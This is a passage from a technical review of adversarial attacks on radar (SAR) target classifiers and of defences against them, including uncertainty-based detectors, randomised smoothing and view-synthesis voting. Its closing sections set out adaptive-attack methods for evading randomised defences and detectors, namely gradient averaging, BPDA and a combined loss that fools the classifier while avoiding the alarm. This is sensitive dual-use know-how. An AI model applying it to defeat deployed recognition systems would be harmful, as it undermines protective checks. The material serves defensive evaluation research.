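No one can compute the posterior exactly for a deep network. Ye and colleagues approximate it by variational inference, which replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, often one with a separate mean and spread for each weight. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,P(w)\big)$$

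The first term favours weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $q$ differs from the prior and keeps $q$ from concentrating too heavily on one set of weights.

To classify a chip $x$, the system draws a full set of weights, runs the network, and repeats this $T$ times. The result is the average of the outputs:

$$P(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(y\mid x,w_i)$$

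Each chip therefore costs $T$ runs of the network instead of one.

### Uncertainty from the data and from the model

Entropy measures how widely a set of class probabilities is spread: $H(p) = -\sum_y p_y \ln p_y$. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, when three classes are equally likely. Writing $p_i$ for the output of the $i$-th draw, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

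$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{from the data}} + \underbrace{I(y,w\mid x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{from the model}}$$

The data part is high when every draw gives an uncertain prediction, for example because two tanks look alike from that side, and more training chips would not help. The model part, called mutual information, is high when the draws give confident predictions that disagree, which more training chips of that kind would fix. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argue for using only the model part as an alarm, because an alarm based on the total would also flag genuine but ambiguous images.

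The outputs in the next table are invented. Each triple gives the probabilities of tank, truck and bulldozer.

| Chip | Draw 1 | Draws 2 and 3 | Total | From the data | From the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tank | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Ambiguous vehicle | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Tank with false scatterers | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
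| Tank after a stronger attack | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.2 on the model part of the uncertainty flags only the tank with false scatterers. The classifier's average output for that image is 33% tank, 62% truck and 5% bulldozer, so without the flag the system would report a truck. The same threshold on the total uncertainty would also flag the ambiguous vehicle.

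The stronger attack goes undetected because all the draws agree on the wrong class. Smith and Gal point out that the mutual information, the model's part of the uncertainty, cannot exceed the total entropy. An attack that makes the averaged output confident enough in a wrong class therefore lowers both.

### Detection rates on MSTAR

Ye and colleagues trained Bayesian versions of AConvNet, AlexNet and LConvNet, a larger variant of AConvNet. LConvNet was the most accurate on clean chips, at 98.4%, but its accuracy fell to 37.8%, 15.6% and 12.8% under attacks with one, two and three scatterers. For each number of scatterers, the team assembled 500 clean and 500 attacked chips from the MSTAR test set, which gave nine tests across the three networks.

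The operator sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The method then tries the uncertainty value of each of 50 clean and 50 attacked chips as a threshold, and keeps the one that detects the most attacks within that limit. Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate (the paper states the reverse). The best choice is therefore roughly the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on the clean chips within the limit. The attacked chips hardly affect this choice, so the defender gains little from having seen examples of the same attack. The estimate of the false-alarm rate also depends on only 50 clean chips. With a limit of 10%, five of them may exceed the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%.

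At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the alarm caught 66% to 86% of the attacked chips, depending on the network and the number of scatterers. At 20%, it caught 81% to 92%. The area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate was near 0.9 in all nine tests, which means the network was more uncertain about a randomly chosen attacked chip than a randomly chosen clean one about nine times in ten.

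The paper does not say whether the 500 attacked chips include failed attacks. With one scatterer, AConvNet still classified nearly half of the attacked chips correctly, and failing to detect one of those does little harm. The detection rate among chips that fooled the network would be more useful, and it could be higher or lower than the reported rate.

### When attacks are rare

Half of the chips in these tests were attacked, whereas in service nearly all chips would be clean. If a share $\pi$ of chips is attacked, and the alarm has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

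$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 chips are attacked. The first row of the table uses round example rates, and the other rows use the lowest and highest detection rates that Ye and colleagues report.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacked chips flagged | Clean chips flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (example) | 20% (example) | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
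| 66% | 10% | 66 | 990 | 6.3% |
| 86% | 10% | 86 | 990 | 8.0% |
| 81% | 20% | 81 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| 92% | 20% | 92 | 1,980 | 4.4% |

Even in the best case, more than nine in ten alarms are false. If half of the chips were attacked, as in a laboratory test, 80% of the alarms in the example would be correct, so laboratory results make the detector look more reliable than it is in service.

Such an alarm can still help to sort chips. In the example, the analyst would look at 2,060 chips instead of 10,000 and find 80 of the 100 attacked ones, provided he could recognise them. Of the chips that raised no alarm, 0.25% would be attacked, compared with 1% of all chips. But an analyst who has dismissed twenty alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one.

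If the detector catches 80% of attacked images, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be correct. Ye and colleagues don't report a detection rate at that false-alarm rate. Their 500 clean chips would produce only about four false alarms, too few to measure the false-alarm rate well.

### Showing the analyst where to look

Ye and colleagues also produce a map of the pixels that contributed most to the label, on the reasoning that a few scatterers can mislead the network only if they have a lot of influence on it. They use guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the input and passes on only positive gradients at each layer. They compute one map per draw of the weights, take the mean $S$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and rank the pixels by

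$$\hat S = \frac{S}{1+\sigma}$$

A pixel that matters under some weights and not under others therefore moves down the list. The analyst sees only the top $k$ pixels.

The table gives the share of scatterers that the maps located, as a range across the three networks. The bottom row is a calculation for comparison, explained below.

| Scatterers | 10 pixels shown | 50 pixels shown | 100 pixels shown |
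|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–74% | 81–91% | 89–94% |
| 2 | 34–51% | 64–78% | 77–86% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 55–67% | 69–80% |
| Random pixels on the vehicle | 14% | 55% | 81% |

The paper recommends showing at least 50 pixels, but the share rises with $k$ even for a map that carries no information about the attack. A vehicle covers about 600 pixels of an MSTAR chip, and OTSA puts all its scatterers on the vehicle. The paper does not define when a scatterer counts as located. If it counts when at least one highlighted pixel falls within its central 3 by 3 pixels, randomly chosen pixels on the vehicle would produce the rates in the bottom row. On that assumption, a map of 100 pixels does no better than chance against three scatterers. The maps with 10 pixels clearly beat chance, so they carry information about the attack.

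The team computed maps for all 500 attacked chips in each test, whether or not the alarm had flagged the chips, and did not ask analysts to use the maps. Analysts would mostly see maps of clean chips, because most alarms are false. A map always highlights some pixels, and on a clean chip these may be the tank's real bright points. The team did not compare maps of clean and attacked chips, so the study provides no evidence that an analyst could tell them apart.

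A map may also highlight the background more than the target. Zhang and colleagues found this in their work on the warping attack SRAW, when they applied Grad-CAM, another attribution method, to a SAR classifier. Such maps show what influenced the label, which may not be anything an attacker added. Ye and colleagues say that their maps do not apply to attacks such as PGD, which spread small changes over the whole chip.

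### Other causes of uncertainty

Any chip unlike the training data can make the draws disagree. A tank with extra fuel drums has new bright points, and so does a familiar tank seen from a new angle. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) recommends Bayesian networks for SAR because accuracy drops sharply when targets have very different orientations from those in training. Zhou and colleagues want future systems to warn of unfamiliar targets or severe noise by reporting high uncertainty. Such warnings are useful, but in an attack detector they would be false alarms. Noise alone may cause false alarms, since *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) found that Bayesian networks reacted to random Gaussian noise much as they did to attacks.

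The tests on MSTAR included few unfamiliar conditions. The clean chips showed the same classes on the same ground as the training chips, at a depression angle only 2° lower. The false-alarm rates of 10% and 20% therefore apply only to familiar conditions, and a fixed threshold would probably produce more false alarms elsewhere. If a tenth of the clean chips in service show unfamiliar conditions and half of these set off the alarm, a false-alarm rate of 10% on the rest becomes 14% overall. At a detection rate of 66%, the share of alarms that are correct then falls from 6.3% to 4.5%.

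Classifiers can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar input, which the alarm would miss. The classifier in *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021) remained overconfident in a changed environment even after calibration, which adjusts a network's scores to match how often it is right. Shaya found a related effect on accuracy with the civilian vehicles of ATRNet-STAR. When no class had training chips within 45° of the test depression angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most classes had chips at the test angle, the few that did not scored only 9.0%, because the network assigned most of their images to the classes it had seen at that angle. He did not measure uncertainty, so it is unknown whether a Bayesian network would flag such images or confidently mislabel them.

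Ye and colleagues do not report how often the alarm goes off when scatterers are added at random positions on the vehicle, or when clean chips show vehicles and places missing from the training data. These two controls would show how specific the alarm is to attacks.

### An attack that ignored the detector

Ye and colleagues did not optimise OTSA against the detector, and the attack's objective does not include mutual information. The published detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the detector or does not try to evade it.

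Results on ordinary images suggest that even such an attacker can sometimes get past the detector. Ye and colleagues took the idea of using model uncertainty from Smith and Gal, who had reported encouraging results on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found several errors in the code for that experiment, including one that applied the final conversion of scores to probabilities twice. After they corrected the errors, the detector did no better than chance.

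Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on equal mixtures of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejects clean images first 12.5%. On a set of small photographs, two versions of variational inference scored 82% and 85% under the one-step FGSM attack but only about 20% under PGD. This PGD attack aimed only to change the label, yet it left the model less uncertain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. A version of the attack that then reduced uncertainty as well was about equally effective on these photographs and more effective in most of the other tests.

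OTSA may be easier to detect because it is a weaker attack. It adjusts far fewer values than PGD and stops once the confidence in the true class is low, which may leave a chip near the boundary between two classes, where predictions vary between draws. The PGD attack in those tests continued for 40 steps. This explanation is untested, since Ye and colleagues did not try their detector on PGD or let OTSA continue past its stopping point.

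### Detectors based on energy, features and signal statistics

*Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) uses an ordinary network and needs only one run per chip. If $f_i(x)$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, the energy is

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

Scores of 10, 2 and 1 give the same class probabilities as scores of 5, −3 and −4, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. But the first set has an energy of about −10 and the second about −5. Higher energy means lower scores overall, which the method treats as a sign that the chip doesn't fit the training data. A second version retrains the network to widen the energy gap between clean and attacked chips.

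The researchers tested energy-based detection on MSTAR with attacks confined to the vehicle, which are closer to what someone could build than changes to the whole chip. On these attacks, two older detectors that examine the network's internal features lost up to nearly 20 points of area under the curve. The energy gap persisted, and without retraining, the energy detector beat a threshold on the classifier's confidence by about 10 points on average. It was weak against a repeated version of FGSM unless the changes were confined to a small region. The detection rates are for a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, if 1% of chips were attacked, only 17% of alarms would be right even if the detector caught every attack.

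This study did test adaptive attacks, by adding an energy penalty to FGSM and its repeated version. The success rate of both fell below 10%. The researchers call this a preliminary ability to resist adaptive attacks. "Preliminary" is fair because they tried only one weight for the penalty, and a poorly chosen weight can make an otherwise effective attack fail.

In *DoFA*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) detect attacks on ship classifiers by measuring how much individual features inside the network contribute to its output. A genetic search chooses how finely to scan the features, balancing detection performance against computation. They report a larger area under the curve than existing detectors against five attacks on the FUSAR-Ship dataset.

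More recent work offers little that tests a SAR chip against the physics of radar. The nearest example comes from antenna arrays. Wang and Sahay (2025), in *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Adversarial Resilience on Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*, let a fast network decide whether a signal is present, or which direction it comes from, and check the answer with a slower statistical test. For detection, the test compares the covariance of the antenna signals in two successive time windows, $\hat R_{old}$ and $\hat R_{new}$:

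$$T = \mathrm{tr}\left(\hat R_{old}^{-1}\hat R_{new}\right)$$

A new signal changes the covariance and raises the test statistic $T$. If the test and the network disagree significantly, the system can use the test's answer instead of the network's. Wang and Sahay argue that small gradient-based perturbations leave these statistics unchanged, and they report better results than several other defences. Their task has an exact signal model to check against, but no similarly simple formula describes the radar echo of a T-72 tank from every angle.

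A test of the imaging physics would suit pixel attacks better than real reflectors, because it might expose FGSM's fine patterns, which a radar could not produce. A corner reflector returns a real echo that obeys the same physics as the tank's. To detect the reflector, the defender would have to know which bright points the vehicle should show from that direction, or compare several views of the vehicle. Mahalanobis and Tandon (2026) use several synthesised views, but to choose a label rather than to detect attacks. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning* (Arun, Soni and Raj, 2026) lists physics-aware defences among the things the field has yet to develop.

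## Voting over synthesised views of the target

A second radar pass would show the vehicle from another side, where a false scatterer might not fool the classifier, but the defender often has only one image chip. A neural network can generate approximate views from other angles. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac and colleagues (2026) generate up to ten such views, classify each one and take the most common label. They adapted the idea from randomised smoothing, which votes over noisy copies of the input and has a mathematical guarantee.

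### The guarantee behind randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. The system makes many copies of a chip $x$, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, and returns the class that $f$ assigns most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation $g$ can withstand. Suppose $f$ assigns the top class to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and every other class to at most a share $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same class for every altered chip $x+\delta$ with

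$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 gives 0 and 0.9 gives 1.28. If the classifier labels 90% of the copies as a tank and no more than 10% as any other class, the certified radius $R$ is $1.28\sigma$.

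The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Adding $\delta$ to the chip moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance $\|\delta\|_2$. For a given $p_A$, this does the most damage to a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move. The share of copies that this classifier labels correctly falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which reaches one half exactly at the certified radius. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about $f$.

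Within the radius, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the defence completely. But the certified label can still be wrong, for example if a large perturbation has already fooled the classifier.

The system can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the number of copies limits the radius it can certify. With 100 copies that all get the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is $1.5\sigma$. With ten copies that all agree, the lower bound is 0.501 and the radius is practically zero.

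More noise gives a larger certified radius but also obscures the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using noise with $\sigma=0.25$. At a radius of 3, they needed $\sigma=1$ and certified 12%. This increase in noise reduced accuracy on clean images from 67% to 44%. The method also needs a classifier that works well on noisy images, so it usually has to be trained on them.

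### Why a bright scatterer falls outside it

If a chip is scaled from 0 to 1, with the vehicle's brightest pixel at 1, a false scatterer with the same peak, blurred into a spot with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, changes the chip by $\|\delta\|_2 \approx 2.7$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 100 noisy copies that all receive the same label, the certified radius is 0.38, about a seventh of that change. The scatterer would fit within this radius only if its peak were below 14% of the vehicle's. Covering the full scatterer with 100 copies would require $\sigma\approx1.8$, nearly twice the full brightness range, and no vehicle would be recognisable under that much noise.

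Brignac and colleagues use much weaker noise for their comparison, with $\sigma$ between 0.002 and 0.02. At $\sigma = 0.002$, a unanimous vote over 100 copies certifies a radius of 0.003. Even a change of 0.001 at every pixel of a 128 by 128 chip has a norm of 0.128, so the certificate covers neither the scatterers nor the weakest FGSM attack in their test.

The norm measures how much the pixels change, which is a poor guide to whether the image still shows the same thing. *TSS* (2020) raises this problem for transformations that preserve an image's content but change many pixels. Raising every pixel of a SAR chip by 0.1, for instance, produces a norm of 12.8. *TSS* randomises the transformation instead of the pixels, for example by drawing random brightness changes, and then certifies a range of that transformation. *GSmooth* (2022) does the same for a wider set of transformations, including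 zoom blur.

Semantic smoothing also randomises a transformation, the viewing angle, but has no certificate. A certificate modelled on *TSS* would cover an attacker who changes the viewing angle, while the attacker here adds a scatterer. The proof by Cohen and colleagues does not carry over either. It works because noise and attack both act on the pixels, so the noisy copies of a clean chip and a slightly altered one largely overlap, but synthesised views of the two chips need not overlap at all.

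### Drawing the vehicle from other angles

The defence uses GeNVS, a generator built for camera images and presented in *Generative Novel View Synthesis with 3D-Aware Diffusion Models* (2023). According to *CrossModalityDiffusion* (2025), the main advantage of GeNVS over the older neural radiance fields is that it can infer an object's shape from very few pictures. Neural radiance fields need many pictures of a scene and cannot go beyond the viewpoints they were given.

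Its last stage is a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate a clean image from a noisy one. Such a model generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing it in small steps. Applied to a SAR chip, the defence works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the chip into a three-dimensional volume of features, using the azimuth and elevation from which the radar recorded it.
2. The system draws a new azimuth and elevation at random.
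3. It projects the volume into the new view, which gives a rough guide to what should appear where.
4. The diffusion model starts from noise and produces a radar image that follows this guide.
5. The classifier labels the new image.
6. The system repeats steps 2 to 5 for each view and returns the label with the most votes.

MSTAR files list the recording angles in a header, so step 1 is easy in the laboratory. In service, the radar's position is known but the vehicle's heading is not. A generator trained with azimuths measured from the front of the vehicle would need an estimate of the heading first, and an error in that estimate could spoil every view.

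Other generative defences stay closer to the original image. DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), only partly obscures the attacked image with noise before reconstructing it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that the noise must be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the image's content.

There may be no such setting for false scatterers, because they look the same as the vehicle's real bright points. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object to treating all pixels alike and add the strongest noise to the pixels that the classifier relies on. In a SAR chip, those pixels would probably include the false scatterer and much of the real vehicle.

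Semantic smoothing avoids this choice by starting each view from pure noise, so none of the chip's own pixels reach the classifier. The chip still affects every view through the encoder.

### Accuracy with one view and with ten

Brignac and colleagues tested the defence on MSTAR against FGSM and PGD, which change pixels, and against SMGAA and OTSA, which add computed scatterers. They computed each attack against the classifier alone, without the defence. The table gives accuracy in percent. The noise column shows results for randomised smoothing with 100 copies and $\sigma=0.002$. This noise level generally did better than the two higher ones only against attacks that were weak or used scatterers.

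| Attack | No defence | Noise | One view | Ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 85.09 | 94.72 |
| FGSM, 0.001 | 57.58 | 64.18 | 84.72 | 94.72 |
| FGSM, 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 83.45 | 94.36 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 82.90 | 95.45 |
| PGD, 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.36 | 94.18 |
| OTSA, 1 scatterer | 59.19 | 62.91 | 82.45 | 90.90 |
| OTSA, 2 scatterers | 33.54 | 33.82 | 80.18 | 88.00 |
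| OTSA, 3 scatterers | 30.51 | 27.64 | 75.27 | 85.63 |
| SMGAA, 1 scatterer | 53.94 | 60.27 | 81.45 | 91.63 |
| SMGAA, 2 scatterers | 31.52 | 28.73 | 80.72 | 91.45 |
| SMGAA, 3 scatterers | 27.68 | 23.27 | 81.09 | 92.72 |

With ten views, accuracy under the pixel attacks differs from clean accuracy by no more than chance would produce. Against three scatterers, the defence raises accuracy from about 30% to 86% or more. No filter in the SMGAA experiments came close to this.

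Most of the accuracy gain comes from redrawing the vehicle. Classifying a single redrawn view, without voting, raises accuracy under the stronger PGD attack from 0 to 82.36%, and voting over ten views adds another 12 points.

The vote helps less than it would if the views were independent. If each view independently had an 85% chance of being right, a majority of ten would be right about 99% of the time on clean chips. The measured accuracy is 94.7%, so on some chips most of the views are wrong together. The same generator produces all ten views from the same chip, so a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than agreement across ten radar passes would be.

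Voting also fails to remove the damage from OTSA. Adding three scatterers lowers accuracy by 10 points with one view and 9 points with ten. If the damage varied at random between views, voting would have reduced it much more. Some of what OTSA adds therefore seems to pass through the generator and affect most views of the same chip.

SMGAA with three scatterers lowers accuracy by only 2 points. Unlike OTSA, SMGAA can place scatterers in the vehicle's shadow. The generator may keep a bright spot on the hull as part of the vehicle but remove one in the shadow, where real images rarely contain anything bright. Comparing the generated views with and without each scatterer would test this.

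### Clean accuracy and the comparison with noise

Brignac and colleagues count higher clean accuracy among the benefits, because ten views raise it from 90.00% to 94.72%. However, 90% is low for MSTAR, where good networks reach about 99%. Accuracy on a single synthesised view is 85.09%, lower than on the original chip, so the generator loses or distorts some of the information that identifies the vehicle. With a better classifier, ten views might lower clean accuracy.

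The classifier is also unusually sensitive to noise. Its clean accuracy under randomised smoothing is 28.91% with $\sigma=0.01$ and 20.00% with $\sigma=0.02$. Noise of 0.01 hardly changed the results of Peng and colleagues, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. If Brignac and colleagues use the same scale, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels out of 255, which should not ruin a network that has learned to cope with speckle. It would have been fairer to test randomised smoothing on a classifier trained on noisy chips.

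The same sensitivity affects the pixel attacks. On that scale, the strongest budget, 0.005, is only 1.3 grey levels, yet it reduces accuracy to zero. The weakest, 0.001, is a quarter of a grey level, so saving the attacked chip in 8-bit format again would round the perturbation away.

The weakest noise also raises clean accuracy from 90.00% to 99.45%, which is strange. Random changes of half a grey level should alter few labels, and nearly all of the changed labels here would have to be corrections. A difference in the network or image scaling between the two columns would explain the jump better than the noise does. This makes comparisons between the undefended column and the others a little uncertain, but the jump is far too small to account for the gains under attack.

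A second comparison gives randomised smoothing and semantic smoothing the same number of classifier runs. Under PGD at 0.001, randomised smoothing scores 45.09% with one, five or ten copies, compared with 59.63% in the main table. The stated difference is that the main table uses 100 copies. That gain is surprisingly large, since going from one copy to ten changed nothing, and *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that the robust accuracy of randomised smoothing levels off at around five copies. Both scores are far below the 95.45% that semantic smoothing reaches with ten views.

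### What a decision costs

If $C_f$ is the cost of running the classifier once and $C_g$ the cost of generating one view, a decision based on $N$ samples costs

$$N C_f \ \text{ with noise} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N(C_g+C_f)\ \text{ with synthesised views}$$

The generator uses far more computation than the classifier, because a diffusion model runs its network once for every denoising step. If each view took 50 steps, for example, ten views would take 500 runs of the denoiser and ten of the classifier.

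Brignac and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable, and it probably is for an analyst who wants a second opinion on one chip. A system that must label every candidate in a large scene could use one view instead of ten, which would cut the computation to a tenth. With a classifier like theirs, however, the system would lose about ten points of clean accuracy and a similar amount under OTSA.

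### How many chips were in the test

The paper describes a test set of 500 chips, 50 from each of the ten classes. With 500 chips, every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.2%, but most of the published figures are not. The defended results appear to come from 550 chips. For example, 94.72% matches 521 correct out of 550, and 85.63% matches 471. Of the 78 defended figures in the main comparison, 73 fit a whole number of chips out of 550, allowing for figures that were truncated instead of rounded.

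The undefended results under attack are consistent with a total of 495 chips instead: 30.51% under OTSA is 151 out of 495, and 57.58% under FGSM is 285 out of 495. Since 495 is 90% of 550, these are most likely the chips that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, but this is inferred from the percentages and not stated in the paper.

The mismatch has little effect on the main result. If all 550 chips were counted, the undefended accuracy under three OTSA scatterers would be about 27.5%, which would make the defence look slightly better. Randomised smoothing would also no longer appear to lower accuracy, because its 27.64% is 152 correctly classified chips, one more than without a defence.

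The 55 chips that the classifier got wrong before the attack could have the opposite effect. An attack doesn't need to change a chip that is already misclassified, so some of these may have reached the defence almost unaltered. Even if the defence labelled all 55 correctly, it would still have labelled 416 of the other 495 correctly, or 84.0%, so its accuracy under the attack hardly depends on how the team treated them.

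### How a false scatterer could reach every view

Every attack in the test targeted the classifier without accounting for the generator. Brignac and colleagues leave to future work how perturbations travel through GeNVS, how robust the generator is, and what an adaptive white-box attack would achieve. The rest of this argument is therefore inferred from how the generator works, and no experiment has tested it.

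The first danger is that the generator reproduces the false scatterer in the new views. The encoder has no separate channel for false echoes, so it encodes a false bright point on the hull as a feature in the volume like any other. Projecting the volume into a new view then moves the false point together with the real ones. If the point appears in all ten views and is as misleading as it was in the original, the classifier makes the same error ten times and the vote returns the same wrong class.

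The defence works against reflectors only as far as the generator leaves them out or draws them wrongly, so a more accurate generator could reduce its protection. If the generator had learned exactly how metal corners look from every direction, it would correctly draw the real reflectors beside a vehicle in each new view. Lemeire and colleagues optimise the SAIPAS layouts to fool a classifier from dozens of directions at once, so the synthesised views would be the kind of images those layouts were designed for.

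The defence also depends on how far the new views are rotated from the original. In views close to the original, a compact scatterer should look much the same, while a long scatterer would disappear after a slight turn if the generator has learned this behaviour. Views from further round the vehicle would disrupt more attacks, but they also show sides that are not in the chip, which the generator has to fill in from what it learned in training.

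This leads to the second danger, that the diffusion model draws the wrong vehicle. An attacker could look for a change to the chip that makes the encoder's features for a T-72 resemble those for a truck. The diffusion model would then produce ten convincing views of a truck, and the classifier would correctly label each one as a truck. Using different random noise for each view would offer little protection, because all the views depend on the same encoding of the attacked chip.

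SAR image generators make errors even without an attacker. According to *GeoDiff-SAR* (2026), older generators without explicit three-dimensional constraints often produced impossible shapes, such as distorted wings. Yang, Tang and colleagues report in *SAR-DisentDM* that generative models trained on few SAR images overfit severely to the azimuths in their training data. Rahimi and Yu report in *Noise-Tolerant Novel-View SAR Synthesis via Denoising Diffusion* (2026) that existing methods for synthesising new views handle speckle and brightness differences between images poorly.

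Testing on MSTAR may hide some of these problems. Like a classifier, a generator trained on the dataset could identify a T-72 partly from the ground around it and then produce an image of a T-72 learned in training. It would in effect be a second classifier that the attacker hadn't tried to fool, which could explain both the high accuracy under attack and the gain on clean chips. Testing on vehicles in new surroundings would show whether the generator reconstructs the vehicle in the chip or reproduces one from training. Generating a view from the original angle would be a useful control. If accuracy under attack stayed just as high, the protection would come from regenerating the chip, and the change of viewpoint would add nothing.

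## Testing the defences against attackers who know them

Brignac and colleagues computed every attack on the classifier alone and then let their defence work on the result. Most other tests of radar defences follow the same order. With $g$ for the defence, the attacker in such a test solves the problem on the left, while an adaptive attacker solves the one on the right:

$$\max_\delta\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) \qquad\qquad \max_\delta\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x+\delta)),y\big)$$

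A defence that removes one perturbation may still let others through. Guesmi and Alouani's spectral filter lost most of its benefit when the attacker kept the noise inside the filter's band.

The problem on the right can be hard to solve even when solutions exist. Randomness may make the gradient unreliable, or a step in the defence may have no useful gradient. If the search fails for such reasons, the defence looks stronger than it is. Researchers studying image classifiers have found ways around these obstacles, and their methods apply to radar with little change.

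### Averaging over a random defence

A defence that adds noise or draws views at random gives a different gradient on every run, so a step that helps the attacker against one draw may hurt him against the next. He therefore maximises the average loss over the draws $r$ and estimates its gradient from $N$ runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}(f(g_r(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_{r_n}(x)),y\big)$$

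Averaging the gradient over many runs of a randomised defence is usually called expectation over transformation. If the true average gradient at some pixel is 0.1 and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, one run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of 100 runs has a standard deviation of 0.05 and gives the right sign 98% of the time.

Tests with a small $N$ can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute part of the apparent strength of random image defences to this. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that the averaging itself can make an attack ineffective, and they concentrate on the runs that are easiest to fool. When Kassis and colleagues repeated that attack with corrected gradients, it beat plain averaging by three images out of 256 on one defence and did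 clearly worse on another. Plain averaging seems good enough if the gradients are correct.

### Replacing a step that blocks the gradient

Rounding a chip to 8 bits blocks the gradient because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow. JPEG compression includes the same kind of rounding.

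In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real preprocessing step forwards but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function with similar output. For rounding, the obvious substitute is a function that leaves the value unchanged. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why BPDA suits defences that clean an image. If the cleaned image stays close to the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaner did nothing.

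That shortcut would probably fail against semantic smoothing, because semantic smoothing outputs an image of the vehicle from another angle. The attacker would instead have to compute gradients through the generator or train a simpler network to imitate it.

A poor substitute also makes the test weaker. On one image defence, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy by majority vote of 72.3% when they attacked with BPDA, and 39.5% when they computed the gradient through every step of the defence. Surviving BPDA alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

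### One loss for classifier and detector

Against a detector, the attacker has to get a wrong label and avoid the alarm. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, turn this into a single classification problem. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's raw score for class $i$ of $N$, and $Z_D(x)$ the detector's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm. They treat "attack" as an extra class:

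$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1\end{cases}$$

Say the highest class score is 8, for a truck. With a detector score of 0.5, the extra class gets 12 and wins. With a detector score of −0.5, it gets 4 and the truck wins. If $G$ labels a chip as a truck, the classifier has labelled it a truck and the detector hasn't flagged it, so the attacker can run an ordinary attack on $G$.

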